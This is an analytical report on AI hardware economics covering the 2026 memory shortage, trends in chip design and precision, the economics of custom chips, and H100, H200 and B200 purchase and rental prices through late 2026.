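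The shortage started with AI. High-bandwidth memory is made in the same factories as ordinary DRAM, so making more of one leaves less capacity for the other. *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 the shortage had spread from high-bandwidth memory to almost every kind of memory. AI also needs ordinary memory, especially for the servers that run AI agents. Counterpoint found that high-bandwidth memory's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter because sales of ordinary memory grew even faster.

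Choosing memory built to an older standard did not protect buyers from rising prices. In October 2026 an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, which holds one gigabyte, cost a record $27.50, more per gigabyte than DDR5 had cost a month earlier. Han (2026), in *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices*, had already described older chips becoming more expensive in July. One reason is that makers stop producing old memory when they can earn more from newer kinds. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that suppliers were cutting output of GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, and moving their advanced production lines to server memory. A settled design gets cheaper only if manufacturers still want to make it, and they may have more profitable uses for their factories.

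New factories should eventually end the shortage, but they take several years to build. *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs* (Lichtenberg and Kumar, 2026) argues that chipmakers expand cautiously because they would bear the loss if demand collapsed. Before then, industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters, according to *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026).

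EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast that DRAM prices will keep rising through 2027, but more slowly. Together, the forecast's quarterly ranges imply that prices will be 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. New Chinese factories could bring prices down sooner, and EconoTimes reports that most of their planned capacity should be available within two years.

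Memory is taking up much of what AI companies spend. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce expects their total spending to grow by 50% in 2027. On those figures, the amount left for everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9% in 2027.

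### Older process nodes

Of the three cases, the 28 nm manufacturing process is the closest to a settled design. Chipmakers still use it for products such as car electronics and display controllers, which gain little from smaller transistors. A manufacturer that depreciated its first 28 nm machines over five years from 2012 had written off their full cost by about 2017.

Manufacturers negotiate wafer prices privately, so their financial accounts are a better public guide to what happened next. UMC, a Taiwanese company that makes nearly all its chips on 22 nm and older processes, had a gross margin of about 22% in 2020, compared with more than 50% at TSMC. UMC's low margin suggests that competition had led it to pass much of the saving from old equipment on to customers, as one would expect from Heim's argument.

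A chip shortage followed in 2021 and 2022, after demand for electronics jumped during the pandemic and carmakers that had cancelled orders tried to reinstate them. In August 2021, news reports said that TSMC would raise prices by about 20% for older processes and about 10% for its most advanced ones. UMC's gross margin reached about 34% in 2021 and 45% in 2022. If the cost of making a wafer stayed the same, a rise in margin from 22% to 45% means customers paid about 42% more per wafer.

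Paid-off equipment helps explain why the increase was so steep. The $5,700 wafer in the earlier example costs only $2,850 to produce once the machines are paid off. Competition might bring the price close to that level, but nobody would build a new factory to sell at that price, because it wouldn't cover the new machines. When demand outgrows the old factories, either the price rises enough to cover new equipment or some buyers go without.

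This is a problem for the idea that a settled AI chip would get cheaper while demand grew quickly. Fast growth spreads design costs over more chips and builds experience, but it also means most of the factories are new and their machines aren't paid off yet. The saving from paid-off machines is largest when demand is steady, but makers learn slowly under those conditions.

Prices eased after 2022 as demand weakened and China added capacity. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, first made 28 nm chips in 2015 but didn't announce its big factories for 28 nm and older processes until 2020 and 2021. US export controls on advanced equipment then gave Chinese companies another reason to invest in older nodes. Chinese manufacturers offered discounts to fill their new factories, and by 2024 UMC's gross margin was back to about 33%. If UMC's costs were the same as in 2020, its prices would have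 been about 16% higher than in that year.

The Chinese expansion supports the claim in *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* that other makers catch up on a process after about ten years. However, the Chinese government subsidises many of these factories, so low prices may partly reflect losses the state is willing to cover. An American developer couldn't count on the same help with AI chips.

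### How closely these chips resemble AI chips

| Chip | Settled design | Competitors | Demand | What happened to price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin miners | No: fixed function, but frequent new designs | A few designers, mostly Chinese | Rises and falls with bitcoin | Fell about 600-fold by 2019, then mostly followed mining income |
| Memory | Partly: fixed standards, but changing chips | Three large makers and some smaller ones | Growing, with a surge from AI | Fell more slowly after 2010, then rose about 4.5 times in a year |
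| 28 nm and older nodes | Mostly: the same process for over a decade | Several manufacturers, with more capacity in China | Broad, with a surge in 2021 | Low by 2020, sharply higher by 2022, then partly back down |

Designers of Bitcoin mining chips order wafers from the same few contract manufacturers as designers of AI chips, and in both markets buyers pay according to what the machine can earn. Mining chips perform one fixed function, yet their designs have kept changing for 13 years, which makes a settled AI chip design look less likely. Nvidia can also afford new designs more easily than the mining-chip designer Canaan, since it spends 7.3% of its revenue on R&D, compared with Canaan's 11.9%.

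Miners are a poor guide to AI chips in two ways, though. First, a year's electricity for the $30,000 AI chip in the earlier example costs about 3% of the chip's purchase price, compared with more than half for an A15 miner, so the owner of an AI chip has less reason to replace it for a small gain in efficiency. Second, doubling the speed of every miner would not increase the set payout of bitcoins, whereas doubling the world's AI computing would let developers train larger models or serve more users. Cheaper AI chips could bring in many new buyers, which would help keep factories full.

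Memory is a closer match because it is a large part of every leading AI chip, so its price affects what a settled design would cost to make. TechRadar reports that Counterpoint expects HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, to approach $4 per gigabit. At that price, the 192 GB in a chip like the B200 would cost about $6,100, roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate of $2,900 for that memory. A chip could therefore become much more expensive to produce even if its processor never changed. AI companies are causing much of the memory shortage, so memory is likely to be expensive when they most want to expand.

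The 28 nm process is an imperfect guide to what might happen to the processor, because an AI chip design that settled in 2030 would use a far more advanced process. Customers for 28 nm wafers could choose between TSMC, UMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and SMIC. There is much less competition in making AI chips, so TSMC would have less reason than UMC had to sell near cost once its machines were paid off. Even if it did, buyers of AI chips would save little at today's margins, because the processor is such a small part of the price.

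## Engineering evidence on whether AI chip design is settling

Some parts of AI chip design can settle while others change. For example, transistors might stop shrinking while engineers keep finding better ways to arrange them. The table compares four levels of design in 2020 and late 2026, using Nvidia's products as the hardware examples.

| Level | 2020 | Late 2026 | Settling? |
|---|---|---|---|
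| Transistors and process node | 7 nm | 3 nm, with 2 nm in production | Slowing |
| Processor | One piece of silicon, 16-bit numbers | Two pieces, 4-bit numbers | No |
| Rack | Servers of 8 linked chips | Racks of 72 linked chips | Perhaps for a few years |
| AI model | Transformer | Transformer, with many variations | Mostly, in its basic arithmetic |

The savings on research and production depend mainly on the processor, because that is what Nvidia redesigns for each generation and what factories have to learn to make.

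### Transistors and physical limits

Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has 54 billion transistors on one die, or piece of silicon. Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in 2026, has two dies with 168 billion transistors each. All these dies are close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so transistor density has roughly tripled in six years. Doubling every two years would have increased it eightfold.

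Many experts interviewed for *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) doubted that shrinking transistors beyond 7 nm would pay. Thompson and Spanuth also projected that, on existing trends, the market could support only one leading-edge manufacturer sometime between 2026 and 2032. They concluded that the trends couldn't continue and that manufacturers would have to release new nodes much less often. TSMC now makes nearly all AI chips, but it has already begun selling chips made on its 2 nm process. Demand for AI has helped to pay for factories that looked unaffordable in 2018.

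Two later forecasts start from physical limits. The first, *Predicting GPU performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022), fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of processing cores explain almost all the progress. Assuming transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom, the model predicts that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers.

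Rubin is already within that range, at about 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Each of its two dies is no faster at 32-bit arithmetic than the single die of the H100 from 2022, because Nvidia has used the extra transistors for the lower-precision arithmetic that AI developers mostly use. In 16-bit arithmetic, a Rubin die is about twice as fast as an H100. Joining two dies also gets around any limit on what fits on one. The forecast period doesn't begin until 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong, but 32-bit speed has become a poor way to test it.

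In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how much computing a conventional chip could do per joule. They added up the energy lost when transistors switch, when signals charge the wires and when current leaks. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than chips at the time. Forethought used this 200-fold figure.

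By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 performs about 9 × 10^15 four-bit operations a second and draws 1,000 watts, or 9 × 10^12 operations per joule. That is about 500 times below the limit. The two gaps probably differ because of how the study converted between number formats, but the limit is far off either way. From the A100 to the B200, 16-bit operations per joule grew 2.9-fold in four years. At that pace, closing either gap would take 20 years or more.

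Engineers may fall well short of a theoretical maximum, and the cost of approaching it could end progress earlier. Still, neither forecast gives a strong reason to expect chips to stop improving by 2030.

### Yearly changes to the processor

Nvidia has no plans to keep one processor design in production for many years. In a March 2026 speech, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, promised "Every single year, brand new architecture" (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). Jon Peddie Research (2026) lists Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman, the next generation, for 2028. "Brand new" is an exaggeration, since Rubin Ultra is an upgrade of Rubin, but Nvidia still makes a larger redesign about every two years.

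*Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Huang resigned in November 2026. According to NVIDIA, the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then said the roadmap was on track. Customers are also moving quickly to the new Rubin design. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter on sale. That was 17% of the company's revenue.

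The next table gives Nvidia's published figures for four generations, with speeds in trillions of FLOP/s.

| Chip | Year | Process | Dies | Memory | 16-bit speed | Speed at lowest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 1 | 40 GB, HBM2 | 312 | 312 (16-bit) |
| H100 | 2022 | 4 nm | 1 | 80 GB, HBM3 | 990 | 1,980 (8-bit) |
| B200 | 2024 | 4 nm | 2 | 192 GB, HBM3E | 2,250 | 9,000 (4-bit) |
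| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 2 | 288 GB, HBM4 | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) |

The B200 shows that a chip company doesn't need a new process node to replace a design. Nvidia made it on nearly the same process as the H100, and most of the gain came from a second die, newer memory and 4-bit numbers. Slower transistor progress could therefore continue for years without processor design settling.

Rubin Ultra will use another new generation of memory, HBM4e, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'*. But adding more silicon to each package may be getting harder. The research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that Nvidia had cancelled a four-die version of Rubin Ultra and kept a two-die version with about half the performance, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*.

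### Why lower precision runs out

A number with half as many bits uses half the memory and takes half as long to move. Its multiplier circuit needs only about a quarter of the area, so a designer can fit more multipliers on a die. Lowering precision has therefore been an easy way to make chips faster.

From the A100 to Rubin, speed at the lowest precision rose 112-fold, while speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose 12.8-fold. The change of number format contributed the remaining factor of 8.75, or nearly half of the doublings. Cotra had allowed for a single step, from 16 bits to 8, that would contribute a factor of 2.

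The factor is larger than two halvings of precision would normally give because Nvidia has devoted more of the chip to 4-bit arithmetic. GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap* gives planned speeds for a full rack of Rubin chips of 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 4 bits and 1.2 × 10^18 at 8 bits, so halving the precision triples the speed.

Chip designers can halve the width of number formats only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1. A 16-bit format can represent up to 65,536 different values, an 8-bit format 256, a 4-bit format 16, a 2-bit format 4 and a 1-bit format 2. If each remaining halving doubled the speed, the two together would add another factor of 4.

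Even a fourfold reduction in data from switching from 4-bit to 1-bit numbers is optimistic. To keep 4-bit numbers accurate enough, Nvidia's format stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits. With the same scaling factors, 1-bit numbers would take up 1.5 bits each, so the amount of data to store and move would fall by a factor of 3.

Accuracy may set the limit sooner. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, built a chip that stores a language model partly in 3-bit and partly in 6-bit numbers. This clearly lowers the model's quality, according to Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, whose author has worked for the company as a contractor. The next version will use 4-bit numbers, according to Willison's *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026). The model wasn't trained for such low precision, and one that was might lose less quality. Researchers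 at Microsoft have trained language models in which each stored weight takes one of three values, though they kept other numbers in the calculation at 8 bits.

Between 2020 and 2026, peak speed per chip grew by about 120% a year including gains from the change in number format, and by 53% a year without them. Counting each die separately, 16-bit speed grew by 36% a year. If precision could not be reduced further, progress would therefore slow sharply, but this evidence suggests it would still be too fast for designs to settle. These figures measure gains per chip or per die rather than per dollar, and newer chips cost more.

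### Racks that change more slowly

In 2020, Nvidia's fastest connections linked the eight chips in a server. The Blackwell generation extended them to 72 chips in a rack called Oberon, which lets developers run larger models as if on one big processor. The next generation, Rubin, fits the same rack. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told customers they could keep the old system and change only the processor, according to the company.

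Nvidia planned to introduce a different rack, Kyber, with Rubin Ultra, which would connect 144 chips through a rigid circuit board instead of cables. The board has 78 layers, pressed together from three boards of 26, and SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that trouble making it had delayed the rack to 2028. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, reports that Nvidia denied Kyber was late. 龙 reports that Nvidia also tried joining two Oberon racks back to back but dropped the idea after cloud companies objected to the odd design and the work of running it.

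If SemiAnalysis is right, one rack design will serve three generations of processor, and the makers of its frames, cables and cooling parts could spread their costs over a longer production run. That would be a small version of Heim's pattern in the equipment around the chip. But a shared rack wouldn't settle the design of the processor itself, and would make the processor easier to replace.

### Models that share the same arithmetic

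The best argument that AI chip design will settle is that AI models keep relying on the same operation. Nearly all large language models since 2018 have used the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Most of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication, which multiplies rows of numbers by columns of numbers and adds up the results. Earlier neural networks also relied on matrix multiplication, so a chip that does it well is likely to stay useful.

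The details of model design have changed a great deal. Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. This reduces the arithmetic but still requires memory for the whole model. Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 models combine transformer layers with another type, called Mamba. AI agents produce long chains of text, which makes memory speed more important. Each change alters the best balance between arithmetic, memory and communication, which gives designers a reason to revise their chips.

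In 2026 Nvidia introduced a second kind of chip, the Groq 3, which only runs trained models and works beside Rubin in racks of 256. Nvidia plans new versions to go with Rubin Ultra and Feynman, so this more specialised line is due to change about as often as the main one.

High production volumes don't seem to stop chip designs from changing. Google now ships enough of its custom chips that it could easily recover the cost of a long-lived design, but it has kept releasing new generations. Bitcoin mining hardware also kept changing, even though its function is completely fixed.

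### Chips for one architecture or one model

Some start-ups are betting that the transformer, or even a particular model, will last long enough to justify a chip of its own. In 2024 Etched, a Californian company, announced a chip called Sohu that runs only transformers. Sohu leaves out the circuits that other networks need, which makes room for more of the circuits that transformers use. Before customers could test the chip, Etched claimed that a server with eight of them would produce more than 500,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and parameters are the numbers a model learns in training.) If developers moved to an architecture that Sohu didn't support, buyers couldn't use their chips to run the new models.

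Taalas goes further and builds a model's weights into the transistors of its HC1 chip. A normal chip has to keep fetching the weights from memory, but the HC1 stores them where it does the arithmetic. It therefore needs no high-bandwidth memory, which accounts for about half the cost of making a B200.

The HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion parameters, at about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Kaitchup gives about 2,000 for a chip from Cerebras and 600 for one from Groq. Taalas claims 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 at a tenth of the power, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas says it measured its own chip and Nvidia's B200 and took the figures for other rivals from an independent tester. Comparing costs by speed for one user also makes the HC1 look better than it should, because a GPU can serve many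 users at once and produce far more text in total.

The HC1 can run only the model built into it, apart from small adjustments. That model was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip in February 2026. The design also limits model size, since even this small model takes a die of 815 square millimetres, about as large as factories can print. The next chip is meant for models of about 20 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would need about 50 such chips, each with different weights.

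Still, Taalas may have come closer than anyone to a settled AI chip. According to SiliconANGLE, only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one AI model to the next, and Taalas needs about two months to prepare a new design for the factory. The other layers could stay in production for years. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas, and it plans to use the company's chips alongside GPUs.

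Such a chip could also be cheap even if it didn't last long. The HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as a chip from Cerebras, according to CNX Software (2026). If its price for the same work were also a twentieth as high, an owner who replaced it every year would spend 5% of the Cerebras chip's price annually, compared with 25% for an owner who kept the Cerebras chip for four years. The HC1 would then cost a fifth as much per year, before interest and electricity.

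None of this would lower the cost of the training run in 2035. Training repeatedly changes a model's weights, which a chip with fixed weights can't do. At most, such chips could take over running finished models and free GPUs for training.

### When a custom chip pays

Google began designing its TPU after a 2013 projection that its data centres would have to double in capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The design cost tens of millions of dollars, and Google claimed a performance gain equal to seven years of Moore's law. Thompson and Spanuth built a model of when a buyer should choose a specialised chip like the TPU.

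A custom chip starts out faster, but its speed never improves, and it costs more because few buyers share the cost of designing it. For the same money, a buyer could get a series of general-purpose chips, each better than the last. The two choices are equally good when:

A = (e^(g × T) − 1) ÷ (g × T)

T = (m ÷ 2) × (1 + F ÷ (k × N))

A is how many times faster the custom chip is at the start. T is how many years of general-purpose chips the price of one custom chip would buy, and g is ln(1 + their yearly improvement). The right-hand side of the first equation is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over those years, relative to the first one's. In the second equation, m is how long a buyer keeps each general-purpose chip, F is the fixed cost of the custom design, k is the cost of making one chip, and N is the number of custom chips. The ÷ 2 comes from an assumption, based on Intel's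 accounts, that fixed costs make up half the cost of a general-purpose chip.

Thompson and Spanuth set m at four years, F at $30 million and k at $50. They compared 2000 to 2004, when CPU performance per dollar improved by 48% a year, with 2008 to 2013, when it improved by only 8% a year. The years of use in the table follow from the second equation.

| Speed advantage | Chips needed at 48% a year | Years of use | Chips needed at 8% a year | Years of use |
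|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 17 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 9 | 27,000 | 46 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 16 | 15,000 | 82 |

When general-purpose chips improve more slowly, a custom chip keeps its advantage for longer, so a buyer needs fewer custom chips to justify the design. The lowest volumes are unrealistic because they would require using a chip for 46 or 82 years. If the buyer has to break even within eight years, the second equation requires at least 200,000 chips, however slow the progress. With that limit, the slowdown reduces the required number for a custom chip that is twice as fast from 1,000,000 to 200,000, a fivefold drop instead of a twelvefold one.

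For AI chips, the general-purpose chip is now the GPU. The required number of chips is proportional to the design cost divided by the production cost per chip (F ÷ k). With a design cost of $500 million and the B200's production cost of $6,400, this ratio is about 13% of Thompson and Spanuth's value. A chip with a twofold advantage over the GPU would need to sell about 130,000 units at 48% yearly progress, which is close to the recent rate for AI chips. At 8% yearly progress, and with the eight-year limit, it would need to sell about 26,000.

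These numbers are rough. Research makes up much less than half of Nvidia's costs, which makes its chips harder to beat than the model assumes. But the model also assumes equal profit margins, and a company that designs its own chip can avoid paying most of Nvidia's margin. Rewriting software adds to the fixed cost. Thompson and Spanuth estimate this at $11 per line of code and note that it also discourages buyers from switching back.

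The model complicates Heim's argument. If GPUs improved more slowly, more companies would find it worthwhile to design their own chips, and each design would sell in smaller numbers. The slowdown could therefore produce many custom chips that share the market instead of one settled chip made in enormous volume.

The history of CPUs supports part of Cotra's case, because service lives grew as progress slowed. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were keeping their PCs for five or six years instead of four. Intel also went from introducing a new process node every two years to every three, and began to depreciate its equipment over five years instead of four. But Intel kept replacing its designs, and it told investors that higher average prices would help protect its profit margins.

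### AI-assisted chip design

AI tools could make all these designs cheaper. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system that decides where to put the main blocks of a chip. The system took less than six hours to do work that had taken engineers months, though other researchers disputed whether it beat existing design software. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which used language models far less capable than today's to write and test programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU.

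Suppose a company sells a million chips a year. A new $500 million design every year adds $500 to the cost of each chip, and keeping one design for five years would save $400 of that. If AI tools cut the cost of a design to $50 million, a new one every year would add only $50 per chip, saving $450 even with yearly redesigns. Keeping each design for five years would then save only another $40.

Cheaper design also lowers the improvement a new chip must offer to justify designing it. A million chips a year at $32,000 each bring in $32 billion. If customers pay in proportion to performance, a 1.6% improvement is worth about $500 million in the first year, enough to cover a $500 million design. A $50 million design would need an improvement of 0.16%. Even if new generations took Nvidia's entire research budget, about 7% of its revenue, chips would need to improve by only about 7% a year. By this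 test, makers would still replace their designs if chips improved by 10% a year, the rate that gives Cotra's twofold saving from longer service life.

The real threshold is higher because a new design also needs new masks, months of production and testing, and often new software. A factory that switches also loses some of its experience with the old chip. AI tools may reduce these costs less than the cost of design.

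AI could also make chip design settle sooner by finding the remaining improvements faster. If chips of the current kind have a 16-fold improvement left, designers who double performance every two years would use it up in eight years. If AI tools helped them double it every year, they would finish in four. Computing would get cheaper faster during those four years, and any savings from a settled design would begin earlier. By then, though, AI tools might have made design so cheap that spreading its cost over more chips would save little.

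## Prices paid to buy and rent AI chips since 2023

No AI chip design has settled yet, so Heim's claim can't be tested directly against prices. But Nvidia was still selling the H100 three years after its release, and cloud providers still rent out both the H100 and the older A100. Their prices show how much buyers have gained from existing designs getting cheaper and how much from new designs getting better.

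### What buyers paid

Epoch AI studied purchases of 24 types of AI chip and calculated that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. For each quarter, it divided the combined speed of all the chips sold by the total that buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that attracted more spending count for more.

To compare number formats, the study multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. Switching to shorter numbers doesn't raise the score by itself, so developers who switched during these years gained more than 49% a year.

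Earlier progress was slower. In 2022 Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year, almost exactly matching Cotra's trend. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because the older one counts every model equally, while the newer one depends on what people bought. Its average can therefore change when buyers choose different chips, even if each chip's FLOP/s per dollar stays the same.

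Something like that happened in 2023, when the H100's share of spending (including the H200) rose from 48% in the first quarter to 86% in the last. Some of the chips that lost share, such as Google's TPUs, offered more speed per dollar, which helped keep the average nearly flat until mid-2024. The faster growth that followed came mainly from two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, whose share of spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. Sales of the H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market with a third of the H100's speed per dollar, also fell to zero, which raised the average a little further.

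### How much of the gain was "cheaper"

By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on GB300s in late 2025 bought 2.9 times as much speed as a dollar spent on H100s in early 2023. The table splits that gain into its causes, with shares on a logarithmic scale so that they add up.

| Cause | Gain in speed per dollar | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| General inflation, which made a dollar of 2023 worth more | 1.08 times | 7% |
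| Lower price of the H100 | 1.15 times | 13% |
| GB300 instead of the H100 | 2.33 times | 79% |
| All together | 2.9 times | 100% |

The H100 by itself gave 25% more speed per inflation-adjusted dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, or about 8% a year. About a third of that gain came from inflation rather than price cuts. By the last quarter of 2025, the H100 and H200 accounted for only 1% of spending, so few buyers benefited from the lower price.

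Over a longer period, the price of the flagship chip hasn't fallen. Speed per dollar rose 37-fold from the P100 of 2016 to the GB300, which is also about 49% a year, and all of that gain came from better chips.

This split probably understates the "cheaper" part. Epoch AI lowers the price over time only for the H100 and uses one price in all quarters for every other chip, so its study would not reflect any discounts Nvidia gave on the GB200 during 2025. Even so, price cuts would have had to be very large to rival the gain from a new generation. A GB200 at half price in late 2025 would have offered 3.5 times the H100's speed per dollar, against 1.76 times at full price.

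Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is close to cost, while the prices of most Nvidia chips include Nvidia's full margin. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much speed per dollar as an H100 in late 2025, though an outside customer would probably have paid more for the TPU. If spending shifts towards chips like Google's and Amazon's, average speed per dollar will rise even if nobody designs a better chip or makes one for less, because their prices don't include Nvidia's profit.

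The study also uses the peak speeds on makers' specification sheets, which real programs don't reach. For some work, the true gains may be larger than peak speeds suggest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips also have more and faster memory and better connections to other chips, which matter for running agents but which FLOP/s doesn't measure.

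### How rents fell until 2025

Rents show more clearly how age affects a chip's price, because trackers follow the same chip's rent as it changes over several years. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reports that H100s rented for about $4.70 an hour when they arrived in March 2023, and that start-ups rushing to train their own models soon drove the price above $8 in the first boom.

Customers who committed to a full year paid much less. The table shows the range covering the middle half of one-year contract prices and an index that combines posted prices with contract surveys, both from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

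| Period | H100 per hour, one-year contract | H100 per hour, composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
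| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

From early 2023 to October 2025, the midpoint of the contract range fell by 44%, from $3.05 to $1.70. This resembles the pattern Heim described, in which the same chip does the same work for less and less money. Savings in manufacturing can't explain much of the drop, because the H100's purchase price fell by only 13% over those years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a market in which providers had plenty of chips and competed to keep them in use before the next generation put pressure on prices. The end of a shortage and the approach of a better chip would both lower rents whether or not a design had matured.

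Most people in the industry expected H100 rents to drop considerably further as Blackwell chips, which compute much more cheaply, arrived in volume.

### The shortage of 2026

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then, according to SemiAnalysis, short-term capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and customers had booked everything due to come online before August or September. Half of the providers SemiAnalysis asked could not supply even 64 H100s or H200s. Some customers divided up their rented clusters and sublet them.

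Demand was the main cause. AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, use far more computing than a chatbot answering one question, and agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code became popular very quickly. Image and video generators added to demand. New open models, which any provider can run on its own chips, brought in more customers, and AI companies had just raised large sums to spend on computing.

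The memory shortage worsened the shortage of AI chips by holding back supply. As memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres because the expected returns no longer justified the cost, so the chips meant for those centres did not reach the market. Large AI developers also renewed the leases on their old H100 clusters, which kept those chips from returning to the market.

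Rents rose even though the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has, by Epoch AI's estimate, grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though part of that growth may reflect higher rents.

Rents for the B200 and H200 rose as well as those for the H100. Ornn, a company that runs a market in AI computing and publishes price indexes, put the B200 at $6.75 an hour and the H200 at $4.56 on 7 September 2026, according to 정. By early November the B200 had reached about $9.95 and the H200 about $7.80. These peaks are calculated from the later falls that SpaceX资讯 (2026) reports in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The rent of an unchanged chip, the H200, had risen by about 70% in about two months.

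For developers who had to rent at those prices, the shortage cancelled out the savings from a newer generation of chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that a B200 cost $9.52 an hour on 28 November 2026. At peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that is 47% more per operation than an H100 had cost a year earlier, at the composite index price of $2.84 an hour. Only a developer who could move from 8-bit numbers on the H100 to 4-bit numbers on the B200 would have paid less per operation, by about 26%. These percentages are rough because the two prices come from different trackers.

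#### Signs of a turn

Prices fell in late November. SpaceX资讯 reports that by 23 November the B200's price was 9% below its peak, the H200's 16% and the newer B300's 24%. SpaceX cut the rent for small Blackwell clusters from $15 or more per chip per hour to between $10 and $12, about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says new curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may free capacity for American developers.

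It is too early to call this a glut. SpaceX offered the returned H200s at about $5 an hour for delivery in early 2027, which was 23% below the going rate but 10% above the rate in early September, when the shortage was already making news. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that prices were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in saying so, but large training runs do need tightly connected clusters. Prices for the B200, H100 and H200 all rose again in the week to 28 November.

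### Why price trackers disagree

In autumn 2026, H100s were available at almost any price between $2.70 and $4. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* collects posted prices from dozens of providers, and the table lists them alongside other measures.

| Source | What it measures | Date (2026) | H100 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Negotiated one-year contracts | April | $2.10–2.70 |
| 정 (Ornn index) | Actual transactions | 7 September | $3.28 |
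| EconoTimes | Actual transactions at specialist GPU clouds | Mid-October | $2.74 |
| EconoTimes | Advertised prices, median | Mid-October | $3.53 |
| Sarı | Posted prices for reserved chips, median | Early November | $3.26 |
| Sarı | Posted prices on demand, median | Early November | $3.92 |

Contract length explains part of the spread. A customer who signs for a year takes on the risk that rents will fall, and usually pays about a quarter of the bill in advance, so the provider charges less per hour. Spot capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice, can cost even less. In Sarı's data, a provider's spot price for chips of the H100's generation is typically 46% below its on-demand price.

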